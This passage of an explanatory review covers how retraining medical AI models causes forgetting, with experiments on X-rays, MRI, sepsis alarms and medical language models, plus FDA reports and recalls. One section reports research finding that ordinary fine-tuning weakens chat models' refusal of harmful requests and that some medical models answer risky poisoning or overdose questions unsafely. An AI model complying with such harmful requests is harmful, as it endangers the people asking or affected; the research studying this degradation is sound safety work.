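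Developers who no longer have the old data could limit how far the weights move. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the distance from the old weights. A pull back towards them strengthens while training exceeds the limit and weakens once the weights return within it. The paper tests the method on a network that had already learned from a large image collection, training only a small set of added weights. After 100 tasks, average accuracy was 0.7% with Adam and 73.1% with STABLE, compared with 79.9% for joint training. These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they show that STABLE reduced lasting forgetting but give little information about the depth of each dip.

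*Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) reports a combination of techniques that greatly reduced the stability gap and needed 16.7 times fewer updates than joint training. A network that forgets less at the start has less to relearn, so a smaller gap can save computing time even if the model is never used on patients during the temporary drop in performance.

The gap also appears in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained four algorithms to balance a simulated pole, then changed how the simulator encoded the pole's position and movement. All four became much worse at an earlier version of the task after at least one change, even though they could still practise every version. The result held across 50 runs of each algorithm. For two of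 the algorithms, all the weights on a straight line between the start and end of training performed well, but training passed through weights that performed worse. For the other two, some weights on the straight line performed badly, so a simple safe path may not always exist.

### Language models trained on medical text

Almost all of these experiments used everyday images or simple simulations. Researchers have also seen performance dip temporarily in cardiac MRI segmentation and fall at task switches in MedCL-Bench, a benchmark for continual learning on medical tasks. Language models are a further example. Developers often adapt them to medicine by continuing their training on medical text.

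Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLlama-3B, a small general language model, on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text from the web. They measured its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions every 5 billion tokens. Accuracy had fallen after the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its original level. The model improved steadily at predicting the text of medical encyclopaedia articles throughout, even while its accuracy on the questions was falling.

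Guo and colleagues suggest that the new training first disrupted the model's general ability to follow instructions, which it needed to answer the questions. Its accuracy on common-sense questions fell and recovered in the same way, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Because they tested the model rarely, its lowest point may have been lower and come earlier than their graph shows.

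Three changes shortened the dip: training several times on a smaller set of text, choosing the text most similar to a high-quality medical collection, and mixing in general text in proportions close to those of the original training. Together they raised average medical accuracy from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. The tests used exam-style questions and involved no patients.

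### When patients would meet the fall

If a manufacturer releases numbered versions, it trains a separate copy while doctors keep using the old model. The copy's accuracy can drop to zero during training and recover without affecting anyone. The update exposes patients only to the loss that remains when training ends, but it does so all at once. With the retrained X-ray model from the first section, the whole loss in Maryland would have occurred on the day of the update, with no gradual decline to alert the radiologists.

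The temporary fall in performance could affect patients if a manufacturer released an unfinished version. A developer who watches only the results for new patients might stop training once those look good, before performance on earlier patients has recovered. A fixed computing budget could also end training too early. If Guo and colleagues had stopped after 5 billion tokens, their medical language model would have answered medical questions worse than the general model they started from.

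The other route is to train the model that is in use. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had also made his speech very hard to understand. Implanted electrodes and a neural network turned his attempted speech into text. Software continuously recalibrated the network in the background because his brain signals drifted slowly. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and rated 92% of 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. His ratings stayed fairly stable from month to month and improved over time.

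This is encouraging evidence from a device in use, but it comes from one man in a favourable setting. The system had only one user, so adapting to his latest signals could not harm an earlier group of patients. He could see a wrong word immediately and correct it, whereas a radiologist may not learn for months that a model has missed a tumour. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a similar decoder whose calibration combined data from different days, which would have given some of the protection of rehearsal. Ratings of whole sentences could also miss a dip in performance that lasted only a few updates.

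Continuous and versioned updating differ mainly in timing. A system could train a copy of the model in the background and swap it in every month, every night or every minute. De Lange and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for testing, with one processor training the model while another tests a snapshot of it. A bad version can be rejected before each swap, but shorter intervals leave less time to collect labelled cases and make it more likely that the copy will still be recovering from a drop in performance when it is swapped in.

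Waiting until training has finished avoids the temporary fall but not lasting forgetting. In De Lange and colleagues' experiment, a network fine-tuned on five pairs of digits, one pair after another, ended with an average accuracy of 19.5%. It could recognise the last pair but almost none of the earlier digits.

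## How much do medical models forget in experiments?

In experiments on medical data, the losses from sequential fine-tuning have ranged from a few hundredths of AUROC on earlier patients to most of a model's ability to outline an organ. Researchers train a network on archived images, records or texts from one hospital or dataset after another, then test it on cases they held back from each.

These experiments measured how training changes a network, and nobody used the retrained networks on patients. They therefore cannot show how often manufacturers release updates like these, whether the manufacturers' tests would have caught the damage, or how doctors would have responded to a worse model. The largest losses came from training with no protection against forgetting, so they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for products.

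### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

Wu and colleagues retrained a Maryland pneumothorax model on Boston X-rays in one of six such experiments. They trained a model on X-rays from each hospital, including a third, Stanford Health Care in California, then retrained it separately on 5,000 images from each of the other two. Each model averaged the predictions of five networks with the same design but different random starting points. Retraining used the original settings and changed all the weights for a fixed number of steps.

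| Trained at | Retrained at | AUROC at the new hospital | AUROC at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | Maryland | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | Maryland | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| Maryland | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| Maryland | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

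On average, AUROC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the original one. The largest fall was 0.268, when the Boston model learned from Maryland images. The loss exceeded the gain in five of the six cases. The exception was the move from Maryland to Boston, where the original model had performed unusually badly at the new hospital and so had the most room to improve.

Forgetting what it had learned at its original hospital cannot be the only reason a model got worse there. After retraining on Maryland images, the Boston model scored 0.610 in Boston, lower than the 0.645 the Maryland model scored there without having trained on any Boston images. The same is true of all six pairs in the table. Each update used only a small subset of the new hospital's training images, and the networks may have fitted this sample too closely and become worse at reading X-rays in general. More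 images or gentler retraining might have done less damage. The comparison did not include joint training, so it does not show how well a single model could have served two hospitals.

### Outlines of organs on MRI scans

González, Ranem and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong nnU-Net*, measured forgetting in segmentation with the same family of networks that Saqib and colleagues later studied block by block. They used public MRI scans of three organs. The prostate scans came from four datasets of 13 to 32 cases, and the scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, came from three datasets of 50 to 270 cases. The heart scans came from 75 cases on Siemens machines and 75 on Philips machines. For each organ, they trained a network on each dataset in turn for 250 epochs and kept a fifth of the cases for testing.

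The table gives Dice scores at the end of each sequence for the prostate and hippocampus.

| Dataset, in order of training | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | Rehearsal | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Prostate 2 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Prostate 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Prostate 4 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hippocampus 1 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
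| Hippocampus 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hippocampus 3 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The hippocampus network scored at least 0.86 on its first dataset after training on that dataset alone, but 0.20 at the end of sequential fine-tuning. The first dataset included older people with Alzheimer's disease, and the last included people with schizophrenia. The hippocampus also filled a much larger share of each scan in the last dataset, so part of the drop may reflect how different groups had prepared their data.

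The damaged networks produced outlines with extra, disconnected pieces. A radiologist might notice these errors at once, but a wrong probability from an X-ray model looks the same as a right one.

Performance on the first prostate dataset recovered as training went on, probably because the network relearned the lost ability from later datasets. González and colleagues found that networks trained only on the third or fourth dataset already did well on the first. When they put the datasets in a different order, performance on the older ones declined steadily. The prostate scores are also imprecise because they are based on only about three cases, a fifth of the 13. That may be why joint training, which should be the upper bound, scored lower on the first dataset than sequential fine-tuning did.

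Forgetting was milder on the heart scans. After training on Siemens and then Philips scans, the network scored 0.81 for the left ventricle, 0.69 for the heart muscle and 0.65 for the right ventricle on Siemens scans, compared with 0.96, 0.87 and 0.93 on Philips scans. Unlike in the X-ray experiments, the updated network still did better on its original data than a network that had never trained on them, which scored 0.50 for the right ventricle after training only on Philips scans.

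Rehearsal, which mixed a quarter of the earlier cases into later training, came close to joint training on most datasets. EWC preserved performance on the first two hippocampus datasets but left the network unable to learn the third properly. González and colleagues tested five protective methods, and none consistently allowed later training to improve performance on earlier data. They concluded that keeping a separate network for each dataset, and choosing the right one for each scan, would have outperformed all five methods.

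### Sepsis alarms from patient records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small, four-layer network to predict sepsis in intensive care patients four hours ahead. They used the archived records of about 104,000 adults at four US hospital systems, in the order UC San Diego (hospital A), Emory (B), Grady (C) and Beth Israel Deaconess (D). The inputs were 40 clinical variables, including vital signs and laboratory results, along with each variable's recent trend and the time since it was last measured.

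With sequential fine-tuning, which the paper calls transfer learning, AUROC at hospital B fell from 0.93 just after training there to 0.90 after training on hospitals C and D. This loss is small compared with those in the X-ray experiments, but its effect on the alarms was easier to see. Amrollahi and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 80% of the sepsis cases at hospital A after its first round of training, and did not change it afterward. By the end of the sequence, PPV at hospital A had fallen from 37.3% to 31.3%, so the number of false alarms for every true one rose from about 1.7 to about 2.2.

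Sensitivity at hospital A also dropped below 80%. The fall in both PPV and sensitivity suggests that the model had become worse at telling septic patients from the rest. If retraining had only moved every patient's score up or down, one figure would normally have improved as the other got worse, and a new threshold could have restored the balance. A change in the proportion of ill patients cannot explain the lower PPV, because the researchers kept testing on the same hospital A cohort.

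Amrollahi and colleagues' own method froze the first layer after training on hospital A, penalised changes to important weights as EWC does, and rehearsed stored first-layer outputs instead of patients' raw records. PPV at hospital A finished at 39.3%, slightly above its starting point, with about 1.5 false alarms for every true one. Sensitivity there stayed at about 80%, and AUROC at hospital B stayed at 0.93. Its PPV advantage over sequential fine-tuning was smaller at hospitals B (25.3% against 22.3%) and C (30.3% against 28.3%).

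The method also beat sequential fine-tuning when the researchers changed the order of the hospitals. However, all four hospitals were major academic centres, and the experiment used only variables that they all recorded. Continuing the model's training on data from a small rural hospital that measures different things could be harder.

### Ten medical text tasks

An update to a language model may add a new task as well as new data. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten public datasets in sequence. The tasks included answering questions about research papers, checking health claims, finding drug interactions mentioned in text, and labelling COVID-19 articles by topic. The main model was T5-base, a language model with 222 million weights, which they trained on at most 1,000 examples from each dataset. They compared eleven training strategies, including joint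 training, in eight task orders. The table covers seven of the strategies.

| Strategy | Final average accuracy over eight orders | Backward transfer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19% to 36% | −58 to −32 |
| EWC | 41% to 56% | −34 to −17 |
| Equal penalty on changing any weight | 52% to 70% | −24 to −5 |
| Rehearsal | 58% to 64% | −16 to −5 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | 67% to 74% | −7 to −1 |
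| Adapters (small added modules; original weights frozen) | 72% to 73% | not reported |
| Joint training | 75% to 77% | not applicable |

In the worst order, accuracy on a dataset fell by an average of 58 points between the end of training on that dataset and the end of the sequence. The task switches that caused the drops varied with the order, and the network only partly recovered. Rehearsal could probably do better than these results, because the researchers stored only five examples per task. The equal penalty outperformed EWC in every order, even though it does not identify the important weights.

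Performance fell most on labelling COVID-19 articles by topic. An article can have several topics, and Zeng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the whole set matched. This scoring may have added to the measured loss, since a network that still found two of three topics would get no credit. Only one dataset had overlapping labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the dataset's other features. Performance generally fell less on question answering and relation extraction (finding links such as drug interactions in text). These tasks have a short list of possible answers, only one of which is correct.

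Larger models forgot less in some comparisons, but size did not help every strategy. Zeng and colleagues tested this with one task order and half as many passes through the data. Under sequential fine-tuning, final accuracy was 23% with T5-base and 41% with a Qwen model of 600 million weights. With Gradient Episodic Memory, it was 69% with T5-base and only 38% with the Qwen model. The two models also differ in design, so size alone may not explain these results.

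Comparing two Qwen models gives better evidence about size. The model with 4 billion weights forgot less than the one with 600 million under many strategies, especially rehearsal and the penalties on weight changes, and Gradient Episodic Memory recovered to 56%. Joint training gained less than three points in the size tests, so the extra capacity seems to have helped mainly by reducing interference between tasks.

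### General ability in medical language models

When Guo and colleagues continued a general language model's training on medical text, its common-sense reasoning dipped temporarily. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, looked for a lasting loss in eight Qwen models with 500 million to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text from the web, then merged its weights with those of the original model. They tested the models on German versions of five general benchmarks before and after training, and again after merging.

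Medical training alone lowered the score on mathematical word problems in seven of the eight models. In one model with 4 billion weights, the score fell from 71% to 58%, and in the largest model it fell from 79% to 72%. The eighth model improved from 48% to 63%. A developer looking only at the average over all five benchmarks could easily have missed these changes, because in seven models the average moved by about one point or less.

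After merging, every model matched or exceeded its original average, and Doll and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. Most of the mathematical ability had also returned, and some models scored well above their original level. The largest model, at 76%, was still three points below its original score. The tests and the new training text were all in German, so the tests would not reveal a loss in another language.

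The merged models did less well on a German subset of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders score against criteria written by doctors. Only two of the eight scored higher than before the training, and three of the four newer Qwen models scored lower. The subset had only 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, so small differences mean little. Even so, continued training on medical text did not reliably improve how the models handled health conversations. A separate comparison of free-text medical answers, judged by another language model, did favour the trained versions.

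*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss. It compares a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on clinical notes and medical literature with Meta's general chat version of the same model. On a test of following instructions, such as using a required format, the clinical model scored 0.22 and the chat model scored 0.53. Their medical knowledge scores were almost equal, at 0.690 and 0.685.

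The gap probably overstates forgetting. The clinical model started from the base version of Llama, which, unlike the chat version, had not been trained to follow instructions. It may never have had much of the ability it supposedly lost. Lyu and colleagues did show that the clinical model could gain this ability with little computation. One merger of the two models scored 0.52 on following instructions and 0.697 on medical knowledge.

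### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, training each version on 1,600 examples from one of five ordinary datasets. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

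General instruction data caused almost all of this damage. Alpaca, a popular collection, weakened refusal in all 21 versions of the seven main models that were trained on it with the standard recipe. Training on MedQA, a dataset of medical exam questions, changed harmful compliance by only a few points. A medical subject therefore does not by itself make fine-tuning dangerous. The form of the examples may matter more, because general instruction data teach a model to carry out whatever the user asks, while exam questions teach it to choose an answer.

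Cao and colleagues also found that the weakened models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though they no longer reliably refused the harmful ones. They fitted a linear probe to each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The separation shrank only just before the model began its answer. Hess and colleagues' objection to retrained probes applies less here, because these probes were not refitted to the new features.

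Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on medical exam questions does weaken refusal. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on MedQA lowered refusal rates to between 62% and 67%. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found a smaller effect after training three small models on about 9,500 medical questions, many of them from MedQA. Harmful compliance rose by 10 percentage points in one of the models, Gemma-2 2B. This training used about 18 times as many examples, counting repeats, as each of Cao and colleagues' runs, which could explain some of the difference between their results and Paramkusham's.

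The effect on truthfulness also varied between models. On a test built from common misconceptions, Gemma-2 2B's score fell by about 0.06 after training on medicine or finance, but a small Llama model's score rose by about 0.02 after training on law or finance.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure safety. Paramkusham found that a program searching for typical refusal phrases had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, so one model seemed to comply with harmful requests several times more often than it did. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematical problems was much safer than the original on one set of test requests and less safe on another.

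Tests with medical requests show the same inconsistency. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,100 risky medical questions about subjects such as poisoning and overdose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, but another medical version of Llama did so for 4.8%. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical models were less safe than theirs.

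These two studies compared finished public models, which can differ in more than their medical training. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test because it compares Qwen3 models with medical models built directly from them. In simulated Japanese conversations, the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and by more for the 32-billion-weight model. Medical fine-tuning can clearly make a model less safe, but nobody can yet predict how much less safe just from knowing that the data are medical.

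### Why the losses range from slight to severe

The raw figures exaggerate some differences between experiments, because a useless model scores about 0.5 on AUROC but zero on Dice. The losses still vary widely when measured as a share of each model's original advantage over a useless one. The sepsis model lost about 7% at hospital B, the X-ray models lost about half on average, and the hippocampus network lost more than three quarters on the first dataset.

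How much a model forgets depends partly on how different the new data are. González and colleagues assumed that a network would forget less when the old and new data were similar, and they measured similarity by training a separate network on each dataset and testing it on the others. The X-ray results fit this assumption. At each of the three hospitals, the model's performance on its original patients fell further when it was retrained on images from the hospital whose own model did worse on those patients. On Boston patients, for example, the Stanford model had scored 0.830 and the Maryland model 0.645. Retraining on Stanford images lowered the Boston model's score by 0.161, and retraining on Maryland images lowered it by 0.268. A change of equipment does not always shift the data much, and some moves between MRI scanners have caused only slight forgetting.

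Models usually forget more when the task changes than when only the data change. The sepsis model had the same task and the same variables at every hospital. The text models had to learn a new question and a new set of answers at almost every step, and they lost far more. When Saqib and colleagues moved a network from outlining the uterus on MRI to outlining tumours on PET/CT, it lost nearly its entire score on the first task. The hippocampus results are an exception, since the network lost most of its performance although the organ stayed the same.

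Longer training can increase forgetting, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw when they gave a network five passes through each set of digits instead of one. Extra passes stop adding to the loss once the model has little left to forget. In the first task order that Zeng and colleagues used, sequential fine-tuning ended at 23% accuracy with either five or ten passes through each dataset. Much of the damage can also come early. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened the model's refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 updates, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 updates.

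The order of the datasets alone caused the difference between 19% and 36% in the text experiments, since the datasets and the training method stayed the same. Training has less time to overwrite what a model learned from a dataset near the end of the sequence, and later data can restore an ability that earlier updates damaged, as happened with the first prostate dataset. An experiment that tries only one order can therefore make forgetting look much milder or much worse than it would with a different order.

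Researchers with archived data can train a model on the hospitals in several orders, then choose the settings that best protect old performance. A developer has to take hospitals in the order they join, without knowing what the next one's data will look like. González and colleagues found that a weaker EWC penalty worked better for the heart scans but not for the prostate or hippocampus scans. A developer who no longer has any of the old cases also can't measure how much the model has forgotten.

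## Has forgetting harmed patients, and how could it?

Studies of adverse-event reports and recalls have not identified any patient injured by catastrophic forgetting. This is weak evidence of safety, because manufacturers have reported retraining very few devices, and regulators' records rarely contain the details needed to distinguish forgetting from other faults.

### How many devices manufacturers have retrained

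Wu and colleagues reviewed 416 AI devices. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once but reported retraining only six. Most updates added functions or marketing claims. In 55 devices, the manufacturer added a new prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. After allowing for devices too new to have had an update, Wu and colleagues estimated that manufacturers report retraining 1.4% of devices within two years of approval.

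The six descriptions are brief. In one of the more detailed ones, Caption Health reported training its heart ultrasound software on 30% more data, from three ultrasound devices and two clinical sites.

The true number may be higher. For another 22 devices, manufacturers described changes to the model, such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", without saying whether they had retrained it. The count also relies on new FDA applications, so it would miss retraining under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make certain changes without a new application.

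Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a more recent analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software version updates of any kind. Many of these updates may not have changed the network's weights. But *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (2022) reports that new versions of tuberculosis screening software appear rapidly, can involve large changes to the neural network, and go to users worldwide. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes real-world updates to clinical prediction models as mostly one-off.

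### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Manufacturers in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, and the usual complaints were misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings. Two reports recorded a death, but neither attributed it to the device. Babic and colleagues did not trace any report to retraining.

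Recall records are no more informative. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted 162 recalls of AI devices. The recorded cause was software design in 68 cases and a software change in only seven. In another 37, the manufacturer was still investigating. Forgetting has no category of its own, so the recall of a badly retrained network could be recorded under any of these headings. The paper adds that the public databases lack details of software faults and of changes in performance over time.

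Other analyses of recalls, which cover many of the same devices, show a similar mixture of problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, including lost scans and wrong drug doses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The reported problems involved how people used the device for 12 of these, software for 11 and unexpected outputs for 10. Forgetting could cause an unexpected output, but so could a faulty sensor or a programming error.

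Caption Health recalled version 1.2.0 of its Caption AI ultrasound software because it was including unintended video frames, according to a copy of the notice in Consumer Recalls USA's *Caption Health recalls Version*. This could produce a wrong estimate of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Damage to the network from retraining might have caused the same error, but the notice describes a fault in how the software handled video.

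### Failures after an update

The most serious reports of injury after an AI update concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market. Since the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025. Two of them had strokes after a surgeon accidentally damaged a major artery.

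These reports are unconfirmed, and the device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The reports also omit the number of operations before and after the change, so they do not show how much the rate of problems rose. The cause is unknown, but forgetting is unlikely to explain the initial rise, because the company had added machine learning to the device, and the investigation does not describe the company retraining an earlier network.

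In other cases, the likely cause is data shift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as its false positives rose. They describe this as drift and do not mention retraining. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers ran it at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, because the new data differed from the data in earlier tests. The trial did not affect patients' care.

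Data shift can also begin suddenly after an update to a scanner's software. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested unchanged breast cancer models on data from old and new versions of the imaging software. One model did worse on data from the new version, and two did better. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update that sharpened a scanner's images, and found that it abruptly changed a diagnostic model's balance between sensitivity and specificity. After such an update, a hospital could easily blame the diagnostic model, even though nobody had changed it.

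The best evidence of hidden losses in a commercial product comes from mammography. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the Transpara software on 117,709 archived examinations from Norway's screening programme. These included 737 examinations that led to a cancer diagnosis and 200 that preceded an interval cancer (a cancer diagnosed after a screening round had failed to find it). AUROC for the two groups combined rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1. The software also gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the table shows how many cancers gained or lost the top score.

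| Type of cancer | Top score in both versions | Gained top score | Lost top score | Top score in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| Interval cancer | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, but nearly a quarter of the 200 cancers moved into or out of that group. A radiology department that relied on the top score would have gained warnings for some women and lost them for others.

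Larsen and colleagues did not show that forgetting caused these losses. The manufacturer had changed the network's architecture, added training data from more breast centres and equipment makers, and changed how it sampled the data. Even two networks trained separately on the same data can disagree about individual patients. The comparison was retrospective, so it put none of the women at risk.

### Why the records could hardly reveal forgetting

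Adverse-event reports describe individual patients, but forgetting is a change in how often a model makes mistakes. Babic and colleagues describe a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be well. The device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be well. If it gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, but no single case would show it.

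Somebody must also notice the error and connect it to the device. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may not report device problems because they do not recognise the device's role, do not know how to make a report, or work somewhere without a culture of reporting. A radiologist who later learns of a missed tumour may not think of a past software update. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a product unhelpful may ignore it without telling anyone.

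More reports would not solve the problem unless they were also more detailed. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Investigators would need locations to see whether errors came mostly from one hospital, and dates to see whether they began after an update. They would also need to know how many patients each version of the device had assessed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports lack this number and that records often don't link software versions to later problems.

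Telling forgetting from data shift requires comparing the old and new versions on the same patients, which few users can do. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel. A hospital may therefore notice that a product has become worse without being able to find out why.

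### A loss hidden in a small group

A model's error harms a patient only if it affects their care, and clinicians catch some errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of a language model used in 16 Kenyan clinics. The review found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events judged related to the model. Clinicians may find it harder to catch missed disease, because they can question a strange recommendation but may not notice that an alarm is missing.

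The danger is greatest for patients who have become rare in the new training data. Suppose that 10% of a hospital network's ill patients are scanned on an old machine. Before an update, the model detects disease in 90% of ill patients on every machine. The update uses mostly images from newer machines. It raises the detection rate to 94% on those machines but lowers it to 60% on the old one. The table shows the effect on 1,000 ill patients.

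| Machine | Ill patients | Missed before the update | Missed after the update | Sensitivity after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| Newer | 900 | 90 | 54 | 94% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 94 | 90.6% |

Overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 90.6%, and the model misses six fewer patients. But among patients scanned on the old machine, the number of missed cases has quadrupled. A developer who looks only at the total would see a small improvement and overlook this increase.

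Doctors could easily overlook this too. A small clinic with 20 ill patients a year on the old machine would go from about two missed cases a year to about eight, and different doctors might discover those eight at different times. The old version could have missed some of the same patients, so no single case would prove that the update caused the error. For similar reasons, radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals cannot assume the benefits of a new version will carry over to their own patients.

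The harm also depends on whether doctors can find the disease without the model. Of the 11 screen-detected cancers that lost Transpara's top score, both radiologists had rated three as at least moderately suspicious, so they would probably have acted on those without the software. Of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, both radiologists had judged the examination normal in 20. For those women, the top score from the older version, 1.7, might have been the only warning. It would not necessarily have led to an earlier diagnosis, because that version gave the top score to about 10% of all examinations, the great majority of them in women without cancer.

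### An alarm threshold that no longer fits

An update can change a model's scores so much that the hospital's old alarm threshold no longer works. Codlin and colleagues tested two versions of Lunit's tuberculosis software on archived chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for the disease. The newer version ranked patients slightly better (AUROC 0.78, compared with 0.76), but its scores were much higher, with the median rising from 0.35 to 0.61.

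| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity (share of people without tuberculosis correctly cleared) | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

With the old threshold, the newer version would have sent 570 more people for testing and found 17 more cases of tuberculosis. Codlin and colleagues warn that the extra tests could overwhelm laboratories, especially in programmes with no radiologist on site to check the results. They found that software developers had given programmes little guidance on adjusting thresholds after an update. An update that lowered the scores would make the programme miss more cases.

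Forgetting did not cause the drop in specificity, because the newer version still ranked patients at least as well as the old one, and a new threshold brought specificity almost back to its earlier level. If forgetting makes the ranking worse, as appears to have happened in the sepsis experiment, a new threshold cannot fully repair the damage. A retrained model can have both problems, so recalibrating it may hide part of the loss.

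Extra false alarms can also lead to missed disease. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as they receive more repeated ones. If an update doubles the number of false alarms, staff may dismiss correct alerts too.

### Trust in a strength the model has lost

Clinicians who use a model for months learn which of its answers they can trust. A radiologist might check every result for patients with previous lung surgery, where the model often fails, and accept its results for everyone else. If an update improves the model for the surgical patients but makes it worse for some of the others, the radiologist will keep checking the wrong group.

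*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment on this problem using a simple game. Participants labelled objects as defective or not, with help from an AI called Marvin that was initially right 80% of the time. They could accept Marvin's recommendation or pay to get the correct answer, and could raise their score only by learning when to trust Marvin. The researchers then updated Marvin to make it more accurate. Team performance improved when the update was compatible with what participants had learned, but fell when it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

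An update can make an AI more accurate but make the AI and its user less accurate as a team. Suppose an AI is wrong on a recognisable 20% of cases. An experienced user checks and corrects those cases, accepts the rest, and gets every answer right. An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but its errors now fall on cases the user has learned to accept. The user still checks the original 20%, where the AI is now correct, and misses the new errors, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

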